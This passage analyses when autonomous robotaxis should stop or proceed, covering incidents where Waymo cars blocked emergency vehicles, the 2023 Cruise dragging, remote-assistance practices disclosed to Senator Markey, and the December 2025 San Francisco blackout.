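Finally, suppose six cars have stopped at one junction. One stopped car would leave room to pass and cause other people 20 points of harm, but six close the junction and delay 240 people by five minutes each, which is 1,200 points. If q is again one in a thousand for each car, the expected harm if all six proceed is 600 points, or 100 per car, so they should go. But if each car counts only the delay it would cause alone, it compares 100 points with 20 and stays where it is, so the junction remains closed.

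| Situation | q | Expected harm of proceeding | Cost of stopping | Better choice | Proceed if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone car, quiet street | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | Stop | 1 in 50,000 |
| Car blocking an ambulance | 1 in 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Move | 1 in 100 |
| Six cars at one junction | 1 in 1,000 each | 600 | 1,200 | Move | 1 in 500 |

If an engineer set the fleet's stopping threshold for the quiet street, every car would stop whenever q was above one in 50,000. That threshold is 500 times too strict for the car in front of the ambulance and 100 times too strict for the cars at the junction. Setting it for the ambulance would be just as wrong, because a car on a quiet street would then keep driving at up to 1,000 points of expected harm to save its passenger two minutes.

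The harm caused by stopping also changes while the car stands there. A car may be right to stop on an empty road and right to move three minutes later, when a queue has formed, even if it has learned nothing new about the scene ahead. A fallback that triggers once and then waits for permission to move doesn't reassess whether the car should stay stopped.

Asking for help can be better than either stopping or proceeding if the remote worker is more reliable than the software and answers quickly. The advantage shrinks with each minute of waiting, and it shrinks fastest where many people are stuck behind the car.

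The rule is hard to apply on a real street because the car has to estimate q and S. A neural network's confidence is a poor estimate of q in the scenes where q matters most. To estimate S, the car has to detect the ambulance, predict that it will need the lane, and have data on whether other robotaxis have stopped nearby. A car that can't estimate S may apply the quiet-street threshold everywhere.

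### What blocked roads have cost

Tandon and colleagues collected eleven entries on incidents in which automated vehicles stopped badly or failed to respond to people. They attributed seven entries at least partly to control, six to planning and five to perception, and gave most entries two of these labels. They attributed only one entry, about cars that drove into downed wires, to perception alone. If the labels are right, better object recognition alone would fix few of these problems.

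The labels are informed guesses from public records, however, and the list is uneven. Five of the eleven entries come from a single hearing in the California Assembly in 2024. One concerns a food delivery robot that blocked a fire truck, and another a car that drove away from police officers during a stop. Some entries describe a single event, while one covers repeated stops across San Francisco that blocked buses and streetcars. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that operators and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. Their collection is useful for identifying the kinds of problems that occur, but not for estimating how often they occur.

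The Austin case on their list is now much better documented. The first emergency call about a mass shooting on West Sixth Street came at 1:58 a.m. on March 1, 2026. In April, an emergency medical services (EMS) commander told city council members that a Waymo car had stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after that call and blocked an ambulance, The Austin Chronicle reported. The ambulance took another route.

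Waymo said the car was trying to make a U-turn after it found the road blocked, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. In the video Fox News described, the car stops sideways, then moves and stops intermittently as bystanders shout at it. A police officer got in and drove it away within two minutes of arriving, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. A car that stops halfway through a U-turn blocks more of the street than one that completes the turn or never begins it, so the disruption stopping causes can vary greatly depending on when the fallback triggers.

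A second blockage that night lasted longer. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymo cars were stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police officers tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance. It is unclear from public accounts whether the cars had triggered a fallback or had failed to interpret the hand signals.

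Austin's EMS chief, Robert Luckritz, said he did not believe the blocked ambulance had affected patient outcomes. That is good evidence about the harm in this case, but the decision rule uses expected harm. The ambulance on Nueces Street happened to have another way around, but the car's software could not have relied on that.

Robotaxis have obstructed emergency crews elsewhere too, including during the San Francisco blackout. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. Texas is introducing rules that require operators to have a license and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

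### The Cruise collision of 2023

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped when it should have, but then did serious harm by moving again. A human driver had hit a woman and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the robotaxi's software then classified the crash as a side-impact collision and started to pull over while she was pinned underneath. The car dragged her 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries.

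Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The car continued driving after the collision because it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Pulling out of traffic would have been reasonable after an ordinary side impact, but with a person under the car, the correct fallback was an emergency stop.

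Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, adds that the woman's legs were partly visible to one of the car's cameras. Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, argues that the car could have avoided dragging her if, after hitting her, it had waited for remote confirmation before moving.

The decision rule supports this advice. Suppose that dragging a person does a million points of harm, ten times the earlier average. Even if the car's interpretation of the crash has a 99 percent chance of being right, moving has an expected harm of 10,000 points. Staying put adds little harm by comparison, since the police will probably close that lane anyway. Pulling over usually causes less obstruction than stopping in the lane, but it relies on the same perception that may just have failed.

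Tandon and colleagues, apparently describing this collision, write that the car came to a sudden stop that caused more harm. Exponent found that the dragging began when the car moved again after stopping, which contradicts that account. The mistake matters for their argument because they use the case to show that stopping can cause harm.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because, according to Cruise, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But it found that Cruise's staff had relied on a video to show the dragging instead of describing it aloud, even though transmission problems kept regulators from seeing it, as ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in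 aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports.

### Why restarting can be as hard as stopping

A single alarm can stop a car, but someone has to confirm that the cause is gone before the car restarts. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why an automated vehicle might stop and seek a minimal risk condition, including a failed power supply, a lost radio link, flash ice, roadworks with special signals, passengers who interfere with the driving, and combinations of events that the designers never imagined. A remote operator who sees only a stationary car may have to work out which of these applies, often using the sensors of the car that has just failed.

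A stop is evidence that the car may have misread the scene. With the middle threshold in the earlier detector example, about one in 106 flagged scenes was novel, compared with one in 10,000 of all scenes. If the car misreads novel scenes and handles ordinary ones correctly, q is nearly 100 times higher after a flag than before it. Without new information, neither the car nor the operator can determine whether a particular flag was false.

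Kröger and Brettin describe three choices for the operator. The car can stay where it is, return to normal traffic, or "limp" with reduced abilities to a better place. On a highway, limping from a traffic lane to the shoulder could remove most of the danger. But the remote connection might drop halfway, a damaged car might swerve into the next lane, or the car's movement might surprise drivers who expected it to stay put. The operator can therefore find both staying and leaving unacceptably risky.

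Regulations give little guidance on what should happen after a vehicle stops. The European Union requires confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone before a fully automated vehicle leaves its minimal risk condition. The international standard ISO 23793-1 requires a person to interact with the system before it resumes. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed procedure in European, German, Swiss or American rules for the period between the stop and the restart, and no procedure at all for a car whose fault nobody can clear.

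One proposal is to consider where a car would stop when setting its operational design domain. The domain would exclude any stretch of road where a fallback would leave the car in an unacceptable position, even if the car can normally drive it. This would avoid some of the worst dilemmas but reduce the service area.

Their evidence is conceptual. They worked through five of the reasons in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and they did not measure how often each outcome occurs. They analyzed only privately owned cars, but they note that a fleet adds problems of its own, such as several vehicles needing the same stretch of shoulder.

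Jang's crash data give some idea of how often a robotaxi fails to drive off after a collision. Tow trucks removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes, and they removed the other party's vehicle in 159. Damage probably doesn't explain the difference, because the automated vehicle was usually the one struck, often while stationary. Jang attributes it to operators recovering any car that can't resume driving by itself, even if it has little damage.

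### Would bolder driving trade delays for crashes?

A defender of the cautious fallback can reply that a car that stopped less readily would cause fewer delays but more crashes, and that crashes are worse. A good deal of evidence supports the first claim. Waymo's cars have driven into closed freeway lanes and onto flooded roads when they should have stopped. By November 2025, the Austin school district had counted 19 times that school year when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, including once when a student was still in the road. The Austin Chronicle reports that the violations continued after Waymo updated its software. Making these cars proceed more readily everywhere would probably make such errors more common.

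In a letter to developers on July 8, 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison complained that driverless vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and had also blocked ambulances and firefighters. He called the failure to detect and respond to such situations "a functional insufficiency" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Making the vehicles less likely to stop overall might reduce the blockages but worsen the intrusions.

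However, cars don't have to proceed in every doubtful case. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 doubtful stops a day, 980 like the one on the quiet street and 20 like the one in front of the ambulance. Stopping every time causes 21,960 points of harm. Proceeding every time causes an expected 108,000 points, almost five times as much, so the reply is right about cars that always proceed. If the cars stop on the quiet streets but move for the ambulances, the total falls to 11,960 points, a little over half the harm from always stopping.

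Even this selective policy causes some crashes in exchange for less delay. If q is one in 200, twenty moves a day lead to about one wrong move every ten days. That is worthwhile with these numbers, but not if the cars often mistook ordinary traffic for an emergency, or if moving near firefighters were much more dangerous than assumed. In October 2025, a Waymo car at a fire scene in Austin backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water.

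An officer directing traffic can see what the car can't, but the car may misread the officer's hand signals. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time under controlled conditions. If the car misreads 3 percent of gestures and a mistake does the usual 100,000 points of harm, acting on a gesture has an expected harm of 3,000 points, three times that of blocking the ambulance. If moving at walking pace reduced the harm of a mistake to 20,000 points, the expected harm would be 600 points, and the car should go. Continuing with more caution, the first step on the ladder, can therefore be the best choice even when driving on normally would be reckless.

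The reply is also incomplete because a car stopped in the wrong place can clearly contribute to a crash as well as a queue. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a cyclist has sued over brain and spinal injuries she says she suffered in a collision with Waymo cars blocking a bike lane. A court still has to decide what happened there.

Some improvements avoid this tradeoff. Austin expects operators to keep their cars at least about 1,000 feet from a major emergency. The EMS commander said Waymo's avoidance zone on the night of the shooting was much smaller than that, and a council member said about half an hour passed between the dispatcher's warning and the zone taking effect. Waymo says it placed the first zones as soon as it learned of the incident and expanded them as the city supplied more information. A full-sized zone in the first few minutes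 could have kept most of the cars away from the ambulances without making any of them drive less cautiously.

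## Remote human assistance as a condition of operation

The Waymo cars holding up ambulances at Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin moved only after responders contacted the company's remote staff. Every major American operator employs people who help driverless vehicles remotely, but the companies had published little about how often the vehicles need that help. On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about this work to seven companies: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and Waymo, Zoox, Tesla, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro, which develop driverless passenger services or the technology for them. All seven replied. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and Markey's office published his conclusions in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

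### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses a construction site with an unusual pattern of cones as an example of when a car might contact a remote agent. The cones might close a lane or only shift it sideways.

Waymo's remote agents respond to requests from the car's software rather than watching cars and stepping in when they see trouble. Waymo told Markey that the software sends a request when more context might help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", so a request does not prove that the car was stuck. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checks on whether the cabin is empty or clean. Waymo's system sends each request to an available agent certified for that type of request.

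The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The agent can rewind the video, which might show a worker moving a cone a few seconds earlier. Zoox also shows its remote workers the vehicle's planned next move.

When a Waymo car requests help, it often sends the remote agent a multiple-choice question, according to a company statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. If cones close a lane, the agent would indicate which one. In harder cases, the agent can request a particular lane or propose a path. In one example Waymo shows, an agent guides a car on a blocked, narrow street to use a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, to make room for a truck.

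The car then compares the answer with its own sensor data. The newsletter Changing Lanes explains that if an agent reports the left lane is open, the software checks whether it can see that lane clearly and whether anything is in it. The car can accept the answer, ask for clarification or refuse. In one Waymo video, the car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it, and goes once the road is clear.

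This check can catch an agent who sends the car toward an obstacle, but it is much weaker when the agent is asked what something means. The car requested help with the cones because its own interpretation was uncertain, and if both lanes are physically empty, its sensors may detect nothing wrong with either answer.

Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests for remote assistance before an agent replies, for instance because the scene has changed. In other cases the car may stop and wait for a reply, as it does for a confirmation check at a dark traffic light. It may later continue on its own, or Waymo may have to send a roadside crew to retrieve it.

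### What four companies let a remote worker do

Aurora's specialists can give a truck information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. Interiano says this also protects against attackers, because the truck has no remote driving function for them to take over. If no specialist answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

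Zoox's rules are similar. Its remote workers, whom it calls tacticians, can assess a scene or suggest a path, and the vehicle decides whether and how to follow it. Zoox says its vehicles can also pull over without a connection to a tactician.

Waymo has one tool that goes further, for cars that have stopped on a high-speed road and are not fully on the shoulder. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour for a short distance, with the wheels at a fixed angle. At that speed, the car would take about 22 seconds to cover 20 meters. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

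Tesla lets remote operators drive its cars. Operators can also give advice, change the route, restart systems and nudge the car forward or back. If these measures fail, an operator can take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less and its own system grants access. The operator can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla calls this a last resort that lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field crew.

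| Company | Help the remote worker can give | Direct control | If no answer comes | Where the workers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers, lane choices, proposed paths | None, apart from the 2 mph prompt | Car resolves the question itself, waits or stops | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Scene assessment, suggested paths | None | Vehicle can pull over by itself | United States |
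| Tesla | Advice, new routes, short nudges, restarts | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Aurora | Information and advice | None | Truck makes a safe maneuver, such as leaving the freeway | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh |

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but the 2 mph prompt is close to it, because a human decides that the car should move and the tool fixes its speed and steering angle. The prompt differs from Tesla's remote driving mainly because the human has little control over how the car moves.

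Remote driving could shorten some stalls. When the Waymo car blocked an ambulance on Nueces Street in Austin, a police officer had to scan a code on its side to reach Waymo's specialists, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and almost another minute to switch off the automated system and drive to a nearby garage. A remote driver might have cleared the street sooner, but would have had to steer around an ambulance and bystanders over a video link. Tesla has not published how often its remote operators take control or what happens when they do, so outsiders can't compare the time saved with any collisions that remote driving causes.

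### Why the wait for a person matters more than network delay

Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. About half were in the Philippines. The figure does not include agents who were off duty. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock requires about 294 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness.

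The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If an agent in the Philippines were driving remotely, a car at 25 miles per hour would travel 5.6 meters in the half second it takes for an image to reach the agent and a brake command to return, and farther while the agent reacted. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no study has established a limit on delay for remote assistance.

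With remote assistance, the car does its own braking, so network delay doesn't affect how quickly it brakes for a child who runs into the road. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent needs to study the scene. The network adds 0.3 seconds for an agent in Arizona and 0.5 for one in the Philippines, so if the agent needs ten seconds, the total time differs by about 2 percent.

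Suppose every agent is busy and a request waits two minutes before anyone looks at it. Moving all the agents to Arizona would save only 0.2 seconds, while having more agents free could save up to two minutes. The wait can grow very quickly when many cars send requests at once, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

Network delay can still make a remote agent's answer out of date. A median doesn't show how slow the slower half of transmissions were, and Waymo gave no worst case. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. But an agent who studies a scene for ten seconds may give an outdated answer even over a perfect connection, so the car has to check the scene again before it moves.

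Markey's office also objects that Waymo's overseas staff need only a Philippine driver's license and may not know American road rules. Waymo says that it trains them on local rules, retrains every agent every six months and reserves the most complex emergencies for its American team. The objection is reasonable, since many requests concern the meaning of signs and signals. Waymo could test it by comparing the error rates of agents in the two countries on the same kind of question. It told Markey that it measures each agent's correctness and handling time, but it has not published such a comparison.

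Zoox said it guards against long queues by monitoring how busy its tacticians are and, if necessary, bringing in more of them, transferring sessions to another center or reducing the number of robotaxis in service. Running fewer cars works even without extra staff, provided the company acts before the cars need help.

Staffing will also have to keep up with growth. In February, Waymo had one agent on duty for every 43 cars. At the same ratio, its 4,000 cars in October would need 93 agents, and the 20,000 planned for the end of 2027 would need 467. For 70 agents to serve 20,000 cars while staying as busy as they were in February, each car would have to need 85 percent less of their time. The company says requests per mile have fallen materially and expects this to continue, but it has not said how far.

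### The number all seven companies withheld

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles use remote assistance, and how often the human's input changes what the vehicle does. None of the seven disclosed the rate. Waymo called it a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not material, since its software resolves most of them alone. May Mobility said its rate changes constantly and that comparisons between companies could mislead without a common standard. Nuro cited security, privacy and business secrets. Tesla cited trade secrets, and Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Zoox and Motional left the number out of their letters.

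May Mobility's point about standards is a good reason to define the measure, as California did for stoppage events, but a weak reason to publish nothing. Waymo's argument about materiality is also incomplete, because if most requests resolve on their own, the company could publish the number that don't.

Waymo's own figures can be used to calculate a rough upper limit on remote assistance per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars gave about 400,000 rides a week. That is at most 106 seconds of agent time per ride, including cleanliness checks and calls about collisions. If each request takes 20 seconds, agents can answer no more than about five per ride on average. The true number could be far lower, because agents may spend much of their shift waiting.

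*Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites figures first published in 2023, according to which Cruise had 1.5 support workers per taxi, who intervened every 2 to 5 kilometers. The original distances were probably in miles, which would make the interventions somewhat rarer. The staffing figure isn't comparable with Waymo's, because it seems to count everyone employed rather than only those on duty, and may include staff with other jobs.

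Waymo's cars drove about 16 kilometers per ride, including empty trips. At the rate Guillaud gives for Cruise, they would have needed help between three and eight times per ride. If each request took 20 seconds, the lower end of that range would take up 64 of the 106 seconds available. Waymo's staffing is therefore consistent with its cars needing help about as often as Cruise's, but it isn't evidence that they did. Waymo could easily settle the question with its own figures.

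Motional came closest to an answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. These shares don't establish whether its vehicles need help less often. Suppose there were 100 interactions per thousand miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed constant, the total would now be about 11. If those 10 grew to 94, the total would still be 100, with 6 about obstacles.

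An outsider could use the rate of requests for remote help to estimate how many agents a fleet needs on an ordinary day and how large a surge it could handle. Quarterly figures would also show whether the rate fell as the fleet grew. Like a count of stalls, the rate could fall because the software had improved or only because the company had raised the threshold for requesting help.

The second half of Markey's question is therefore at least as useful as the first. Two fleets might each send one request every ten miles, but in one the human confirms the car's plan 99 times out of 100, while in the other the human changes it half the time. The first fleet might manage almost as well without human help, while the second depends heavily on it. An even better measure would count the requests after which the car could not have continued without an answer.

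Waymo's weekly total of 400,000 driverless rides shows that its cars don't need drivers, but not how much they need remote assistance. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, define "rider-only" operation as having no human driver in the vehicle or at a distance. This definition excludes remote driving but not remote assistance, so a trip on which a remote agent answered ten questions counts the same as one with no contact.

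### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). After stopping, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

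The car had made the right choice before it asked for help, and the human's answer reversed it. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office rightly cites this case as a reason for doubt. The path past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have given the car no reason to reject the answer. To reject it, the car would have had to give more weight to its own detection of the lights and stop arms than to the agent's judgment, and it had asked because it was not fully confident in that detection.

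It seems unlikely that the agent lacked an American license or received old images over a slow connection, though the report from Markey's office also raises these possibilities. The agent worked in Michigan, not the Philippines, and Waymo's median delay to its American centers is 150 milliseconds. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so an image a fraction of a second old would probably have shown them too. The NTSB has not yet explained the error.

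A hypothetical example shows why a car might need more than a single "no" before it drives on. Suppose that cars ask this question 1,000 times, that the signals are active in 900 of those cases, and that agents answer correctly 99 percent of the time. Agents will wrongly say no 9 times when the signals are active, and correctly say no 99 times when they are not. One "no" in twelve is then wrong, so a car that treated a single "no" as permission to drive would pass an active school bus after one in every twelve of those answers.

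A second agent would reduce the error rate to about one in 1,100 if the two made mistakes independently, but they might not, since both would see the same camera images. Checking twice would double the agents' work on these requests. That seems justified, because the requests involve children crossing a road and arise only when a car's software has low confidence.

In an older case of the same kind, a Waymo car ran a red light in San Francisco in January 2024 because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, as Koopman recounts in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA confirms that the car started moving from a stop while facing the red light, and that neither the moped nor its rider touched the car. Two cases are too few to estimate how often remote workers are wrong, and the public would not normally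 hear of a wrong answer that had no visible consequence.

Errors by remote assistants explain only some of Waymo's problems with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo reported a software defect in which cars that had stopped for a bus "would proceed again" before the bus stopped signaling, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The defect could occur without any human involvement. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November, about two months before the East Oltorf Street car passed the bus.

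Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA also happened after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars on November 9, 2026, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. If many of those violations followed a wrong answer from a remote agent, correcting the car's perception again would not be enough. Waymo would also have to change the question sent to its agents, their training, or the weight its software gives their answers.

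Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, although violations can go unrecorded or unticketed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a March 25 case in which a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that was loading students.

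### Safe without help, but not in service without it

The companies describe remote assistance as advice and say their vehicles would be safe without it. Under Aurora's requirements, if a specialist fails to respond for whatever reason, "the safety of the truck should not be affected". Waymo says it does not design assistance requests to help avoid collisions, because the car has to do that in real time.

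Koopman, the safety engineer who analyzed the Cruise dragging, thinks "advice" understates the human's role. Detecting a traffic light's color is part of driving, so in his view a person who supplies the color is doing some of the driving. Waymo calls an agent's input just one additional input to its software. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input among many to a modern car's computer. He suggests classifying a Waymo car that is waiting for help as SAE Level 2, which requires a human to supervise the automation constantly.

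The comparison with the pedal is persuasive about responsibility, because the moped and school-bus cases show that one wrong input can set a car in motion. The Level 2 label fits less well, because a Level 2 driver watches the road continuously and can brake at any moment, while a Waymo agent answers a question and moves on to another car. The label could falsely reassure people that somebody is supervising the car.

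Much of this disagreement is easier to resolve if we separate safety, or how often a vehicle causes harm, from availability, or how often it can continue its trip. A truck that pulls off the freeway when nobody answers may be safe, but it is no longer delivering its cargo. The companies can therefore be right that their vehicles are safe without remote help, while the critics are right that the service depends on that help.

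The companies' own descriptions support the critics on the availability of remote help. Waymo's cars are supposed to find a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection, and Motional's vehicles remain in a minimal risk condition if nobody can resolve the problem remotely. Markey's office infers from such rules that the vehicles rely on human guidance to get through uncertain situations. That is true when the vehicles ask for help and can't find an answer alone. Without data on how often this happens, nobody outside the companies can tell whether such situations make up a large or a tiny part of the vehicles' driving.

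The evidence on safety is less direct than the companies suggest. Waymo's low crash rate reflects its cars and remote staff working together, so we can't tell from it how the cars would do alone. Remote staff may have prevented some crashes by identifying a closed lane, but they also contributed to the moped rider's fall. Koopman argues that regulators should judge the cars and staff together, which is sensible for a service that always operates with remote staff.

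An operator could test the claim that its cars don't depend on remote assistance for safety by turning that assistance off on a sample of trips, with a trained specialist in the driver's seat. If the specialists had to prevent no more crashes than usual, the claim would be much stronger. The number of trips that ended with a stalled car would measure how much the service's availability depends on remote staff. Waymo already has specialists testing on California's freeways, so it could run this test without setting up a new kind of operation.

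Availability and safety also affect each other, because a car that stops to wait becomes a safety problem if it blocks an ambulance. Aurora's fallback is safe only if there is a shoulder to pull onto, and Waymo's only if the car stops where other vehicles can pass.

Remote workers can also add safety when the car could act alone. A Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a student, who reported minor injuries, and the car stopped in its lane. An agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, the NTSB reports. Waymo told Markey that its cars are supposed to pull over after a detected collision with or without a human's confirmation. The cars therefore don't have to wait for remote staff, but they can move without the remote check that Koopman recommended after the Cruise dragging.

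In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), Koopman predicts that companies won't stop using remote humans this decade and probably won't in the next. He expects companies to reduce the time those humans spend on each car, which would let one agent support more vehicles. This saves money, but a company that staffs for the average day has fewer people to spare when an event affects hundreds of cars. A post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society calls for emergency plans that allow for "overwhelmed remote assistants" and retrieval crews.

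## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: when requests for help outran the people answering

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the area, and Waymo's cars sent more confirmation checks than the company's remote agents could answer promptly. Many cars sat at intersections while they waited for answers.

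Most of the public evidence comes from two filings with the CPUC. Waymo answered the regulator's questions on January 30, 2026. Two weeks later, the city gave its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on records from the agency and from the city's fire and emergency departments.

### From noon to midnight

The first traffic lights failed at about noon. According to Waymo, its cars crossed dark junctions and served passengers for the next few hours without notable trouble. But the city recorded that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic to make room for other crews.

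Waymo began calling cars back to its depots at about 3 p.m. because some of its facilities had lost power. Around the same time, the city's 911 dispatchers started phoning the company's hotline for first responders. At 4 p.m., Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that its cars were still serving the city, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a later Chronicle report.

At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and remote agents took longer to answer. The city sent an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

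Firefighters in Chinatown had a similar problem. The first unit reached a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:36 p.m., but a Waymo car blocked the avenue when another unit tried to follow. The city had already messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire truck.

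Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. The city nevertheless received its largest number of reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

Waymo's cars were still on the streets after it suspended service. Sam Cooper, the company's incident response manager, later told city supervisors that Waymo did not immediately cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations (reported by The Voice of San Francisco). Empty cars still had to find somewhere to park, or drive back to a depot through the same dark junctions. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

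### What the numbers count

Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. The total includes any car that drove through, even if it took only five minutes, so there were probably fewer than 829 in the area at any one moment.

These 829 cars had 1,593 stoppage events, an average of 1.9 per car, though some cars may have stopped five times and others never. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistook events for cars and reported more than 1,500 "confused robotaxis". The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) made the same mistake in its summary of the March hearing.

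The count also covers stops from every cause, which Waymo says may include other drivers' erratic behavior and ordinary waits in traffic. It leaves out stops of less than two minutes, however many people they delayed.

Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This is good evidence that most of the cars had not broken down, but it doesn't show how long they were stopped. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

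The remaining stopped cars had to be retrieved manually. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved a car in two cases. SFCTA put the total at 63 or more. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so not every retrieval cleared a blocked street.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's December 23 post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. If all 1,593 stoppage events had happened at dark signals, and every car that drove on were counted among the 7,000 crossings, about 1,530 crossings, or 22 percent, would have involved a wait of two minutes or more. The true share must be lower because some stops had other causes. This fits Waymo's statement that its cars recognized dark signals successfully in the vast majority of situations.

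However, an average for the whole day can hide a higher rate of long stops in the evening. If 5,000 of the crossings came before 5 p.m. and involved no long wait, the 1,530 stops could account for about three quarters of the remaining 2,000. This split is hypothetical because Waymo has not published its crossings by the hour.

The city's count is much smaller. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It merged repeated reports of the same incident and left out complaints that gave no location. About a quarter of the incidents involved several vehicles, and about a fifth of the reports mentioned emergency services. In seven, stalled Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or trams, one of them for 41 minutes.

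SFMTA believes it missed many incidents because its staff were busy keeping the service running. People who had seen videos of stalled robotaxis that evening may also have been quicker than usual to report one, which would bias the count upward. The sevenfold rise shows that something unusual happened, but it is a poor measure of how much traffic the cars blocked.

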